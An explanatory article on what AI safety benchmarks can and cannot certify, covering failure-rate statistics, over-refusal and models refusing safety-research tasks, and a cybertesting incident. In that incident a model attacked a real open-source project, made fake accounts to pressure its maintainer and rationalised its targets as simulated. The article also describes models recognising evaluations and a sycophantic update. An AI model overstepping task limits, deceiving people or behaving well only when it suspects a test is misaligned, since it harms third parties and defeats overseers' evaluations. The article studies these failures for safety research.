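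The best way to test a safety method is to compare two versions of the same model, one with the method and one without. General ability stays roughly constant between them, so it can't explain any gain. A refusal score still needs an over-refusal score beside it, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of test, so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

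A comparison between a model and its more capable successor is harder to interpret. The newer model may be more truthful or less biased, but the developer can claim progress from safety work only if the gain exceeds what the increase in capability would predict. Ren and colleagues therefore want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

None of these scores can rank models by total harm, because that also depends on how many people use each model and for what. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

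## What a passed safety test can certify

A model that gets through 1,000 safety prompts without a failure could still fail up to 300,000 times in 100 million conversations. Even that limit holds only if real conversations resemble the prompts and the model behaves the same way outside tests. A clean safety score can certify some narrow claims, in the sense of giving others strong enough grounds to rely on them, but not the broad claim that the model is safe.

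### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing on every prompt, and a developer runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n independent trials of a safety test, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

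| Clean trials | Highest failure rate the result allows | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a small test can't distinguish a very safe model from a moderately safe one. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 trials, yet it would occur about 10,000 times in 100 million conversations. A developer may have other reasons to expect a low rate, such as the record of earlier models, but then the claim rests on those reasons as well as on the test.

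Repeated templates and missed failures, both common in safety tests, make the limit weaker than it looks. Benchmark makers often write a few templates and fill in different details. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and a model treats every version of a template alike, the test has only 50 independent trials and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%. If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × s), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit.

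Refusals can also reduce the number of useful trials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with safety research. A model that declines a task hasn't sabotaged it, but the trial doesn't show how it would have done the work. If half of 1,000 trials ended in refusals, the limit on the sabotage rate in the other half would be 0.6%.

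Small counts make rankings unreliable as well. Suppose one model fails three of 1,000 prompts and another fails none. If the two were equally safe, three failures would all fall on the same model a quarter of the time. A leaderboard would show the second model as the clear winner, though the evidence that it is safer is weak.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few developers will run three million trials for every kind of harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, proposes getting more information from each prompt instead. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. An ordinary pass/fail test would almost always record a pass for this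 prompt, just as it would for a prompt whose elicitation probability is one in a billion.

The method works as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each word, without generating thousands of answers.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a curve to them and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

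Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The curve assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants to be estimated. The statistical theory of extreme values makes this pattern plausible, but doesn't guarantee it for every model or behavior.

In a hypothetical example, the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is this minimum chance for the riskiest 1 in n prompts, then −log₁₀ Q falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, it reaches about 1.8 at n = 100,000, which means the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer. A developer who tried 1,000 of the prompts once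 each would almost certainly see no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the other forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests' scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

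The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't learn from failed attempts. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in a small sample. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 requests to 100,000, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would span six. The method is most useful as a warning, since it can reveal a problem before any failure occurs, and is much less reliable as proof that a widely used product will have no failures.

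### Right once and right every time

Repeating the same prompt can also reveal faults that a standard accuracy score does not show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four that vary the wording, names or layout but keep the same task.

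The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times. If a model gets c of the six right, the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. For a model that gets five of the six right, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but this measure of consistency is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the figures for all four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. One wrong answer in 24 is enough to lower a family's score from 100% to 33%.

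The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family, so the models could do the tasks, but not every time.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster on certain tasks, especially vision tasks, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models.

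Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had gotten wrong, so these results don't show how often the models fail on easy questions in general. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Nobody tested how consistently one person would answer the same question if asked repeatedly.

"Humanity's First Exam" tests ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. A chatbot that refuses each harmful request 99% of the time, independently, has about a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts. Another chatbot's failures might cluster, so that it always refuses 99 kinds of request and always complies with the hundredth. Both have a refusal score of 99%. The second is easier to repair once its developer finds the weakness, but far more dangerous if a malicious user finds it first.

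### Users, attackers and faults that nobody tested

The rule of three treats test prompts as a random sample of what people will ask. Benchmark makers usually choose them for variety or difficulty, so a failure rate on the test isn't the probability of a failure in use. Yu and colleagues suggest a rough correction:

estimated frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind.

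They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so its failure rate was a little over twice as high for hate. Requests involving hate were also almost three times as common, so the estimated frequency of hate-related failures was about six times as high, at around 7 per 100,000 requests compared with 1 per 100,000.

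The correction still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts of the same kind. It also leaves out severity, and the more frequent failure may not be the more harmful one.

Attackers are harder to test for because they look for whatever the model handles badly and change their approach when an attempt fails. A developer can therefore learn little from random sampling about what attackers will find.

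Running a safety test more times can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't measure. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed state which risks they leave out. By their classification, two of the 210 test for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering users, although by the company's account it had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the update on April 25, 2025. Users soon shared examples of the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and said the update had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

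OpenAI had no test before release that specifically tracked sycophancy, so running its existing tests more often wouldn't have helped. The testers' unease was better evidence than the scores, although one case can't show how often such hunches are right. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process. These can catch sycophancy if it returns, but they don't protect against unfamiliar faults.

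### What a model did and what it answered when asked

Many safety benchmarks ask a model questions or have it judge someone else's conduct. The results are useful evidence about the model's behavior only if the model acts on the judgments it gives. AISI could examine this closely after one of its own tests went wrong.

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. To do this, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, describes 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI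 cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It tried to reach the data through a supply-chain attack (hiding malicious code in software that others rely on). Its target was a real open-source project with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted the code, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

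During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

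With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

Every model in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, it said the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the seven models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

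Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, but human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, and Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training to complete tasks, though they had little direct evidence about how Anthropic had trained the model.

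This gap weakens the case for relying on question-and-answer tests. A model could correctly label an attack as harmful in every benchmark question and still carry one out halfway through a difficult job. The experiments covered only cybersecurity challenges, so the gap may be smaller in other work, but a developer can't assume that without testing what the model does.

### When a model recognizes a test

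Järviniemi and colleagues then built a wider test of 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. In the runs where a model didn't try this, they examined its written reasoning to find out why.

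| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
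| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model carried out an attack, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack when doing so is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong or out of scope, which is more reassuring. Even so, 300 runs without an attack would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

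Another weakness of Opus 5.5's result is that Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model keeps to its intended limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though 45% of its answers mentioned alignment when the researchers asked it afterward what the test was for. The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better, or because they recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers don't rule out better training, but they say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to it.

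Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Its measured failure rate would be only 1%, but its failure rate in real use would be 10% if nothing made it suspect a test. Recognized tests also weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If a model recognizes 900 of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so a result with no failures allows a failure rate of up to about 3% instead of 0.3%.

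A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without realizing that the test is about its conduct. It may then do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test would overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. Astra's 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still violated the limits of its task.

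An attack can do harm even if the model believes its targets are simulated, because that belief can be wrong, as it was in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight if the model has recognized that it is in an alignment evaluation. All these rates are based on what models write in their reasoning or say when asked afterward, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

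### An outside review of a safety case

Developers of the most advanced models don't rely on benchmarks alone. To assess the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the claims that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also concedes that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

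In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

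The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. An independent check under those terms is still better than none, particularly when it results in public criticism.

How long a "low" rating remains reliable depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it can't carry out a dangerous plan, the rating may not hold for the next, more capable model, but it might if the model is safe because it reliably keeps to its limits. METR's agreement with the rating was based mostly on lack of ability.

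Capability tests can also become less informative as models improve. The same August report covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. According to the blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to show how capable they were. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more non-public data for this second review.

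Outside access can reveal failures a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems. The search found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

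Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts, which gives less than one in 100 million, does not produce a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic deliberately searched very widely, including many tests unrelated to hacking, and most of the transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The rule of three applies only to trials in which the failure could have happened and the search would have found it.

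### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly treats benchmarks as one part of a larger assessment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, lists benchmarks as one possible method alongside adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Under the code, developers should try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as realistic attackers would, and guard against models that deceive their evaluators. They should also run open-ended tests, use independent outside evaluators in most cases, and monitor models after release.

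Under the code, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk, with a safety margin for the limitations of their tests. The code doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of clean trials. This flexibility makes sense for harms that nobody can yet quantify, but two companies can both follow the code while relying on evidence of very different strength.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed testing methods in two voluntary documents. A draft guide to automated benchmarks advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, to report statistical uncertainty, and to qualify their claims. A companion document on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A safety score is usually good evidence of accuracy on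 the benchmark's own questions, but it supports a claim about the wider range only if those questions are a fair sample of it.

These documents address many of the right weaknesses, but most of their advice is about how to run and report an evaluation. A company can follow it carefully and still lack enough evidence to rule out a rare failure.

### Claims a safety benchmark can support

One confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, whereas a thousand passes only put an upper limit on how common the fault is likely to be under the test's conditions. Safety benchmarks are therefore better for finding known faults and checking repairs than for supporting a general claim of safety. The table is valid only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests, and many safety tests do not.

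| Claim | Can a benchmark support it alone? | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a known fault | Yes | A failure that someone has checked by hand |
| An update has not undone an earlier fix | Yes, for the cases tested | The same cases before and after, and enough of them to detect a relapse |
| Model A does better than model B on these items | Yes | The same scoring for both, and a gap too large to be chance |
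| Ordinary requests of this kind fail less than once in 1,000 | Only with representative, independent trials | About 3,000 clean trials, a grader that catches failures, and a model that behaves the same outside tests |
| No rare failure will occur in 100 million conversations | No | Forecasts from riskier prompts, monitoring after release, and limits on the damage one failure can do |
| Determined attackers will not succeed | No | Repeated adversarial testing by experts, and safeguards outside the model |
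| The model has no faults of kinds that nobody tested | No | Open-ended testing and reports from real use, which can reduce the doubt but not remove it |
| The model will act as it did in the test | No | Records of its actions in real work, as well as its answers to questions |
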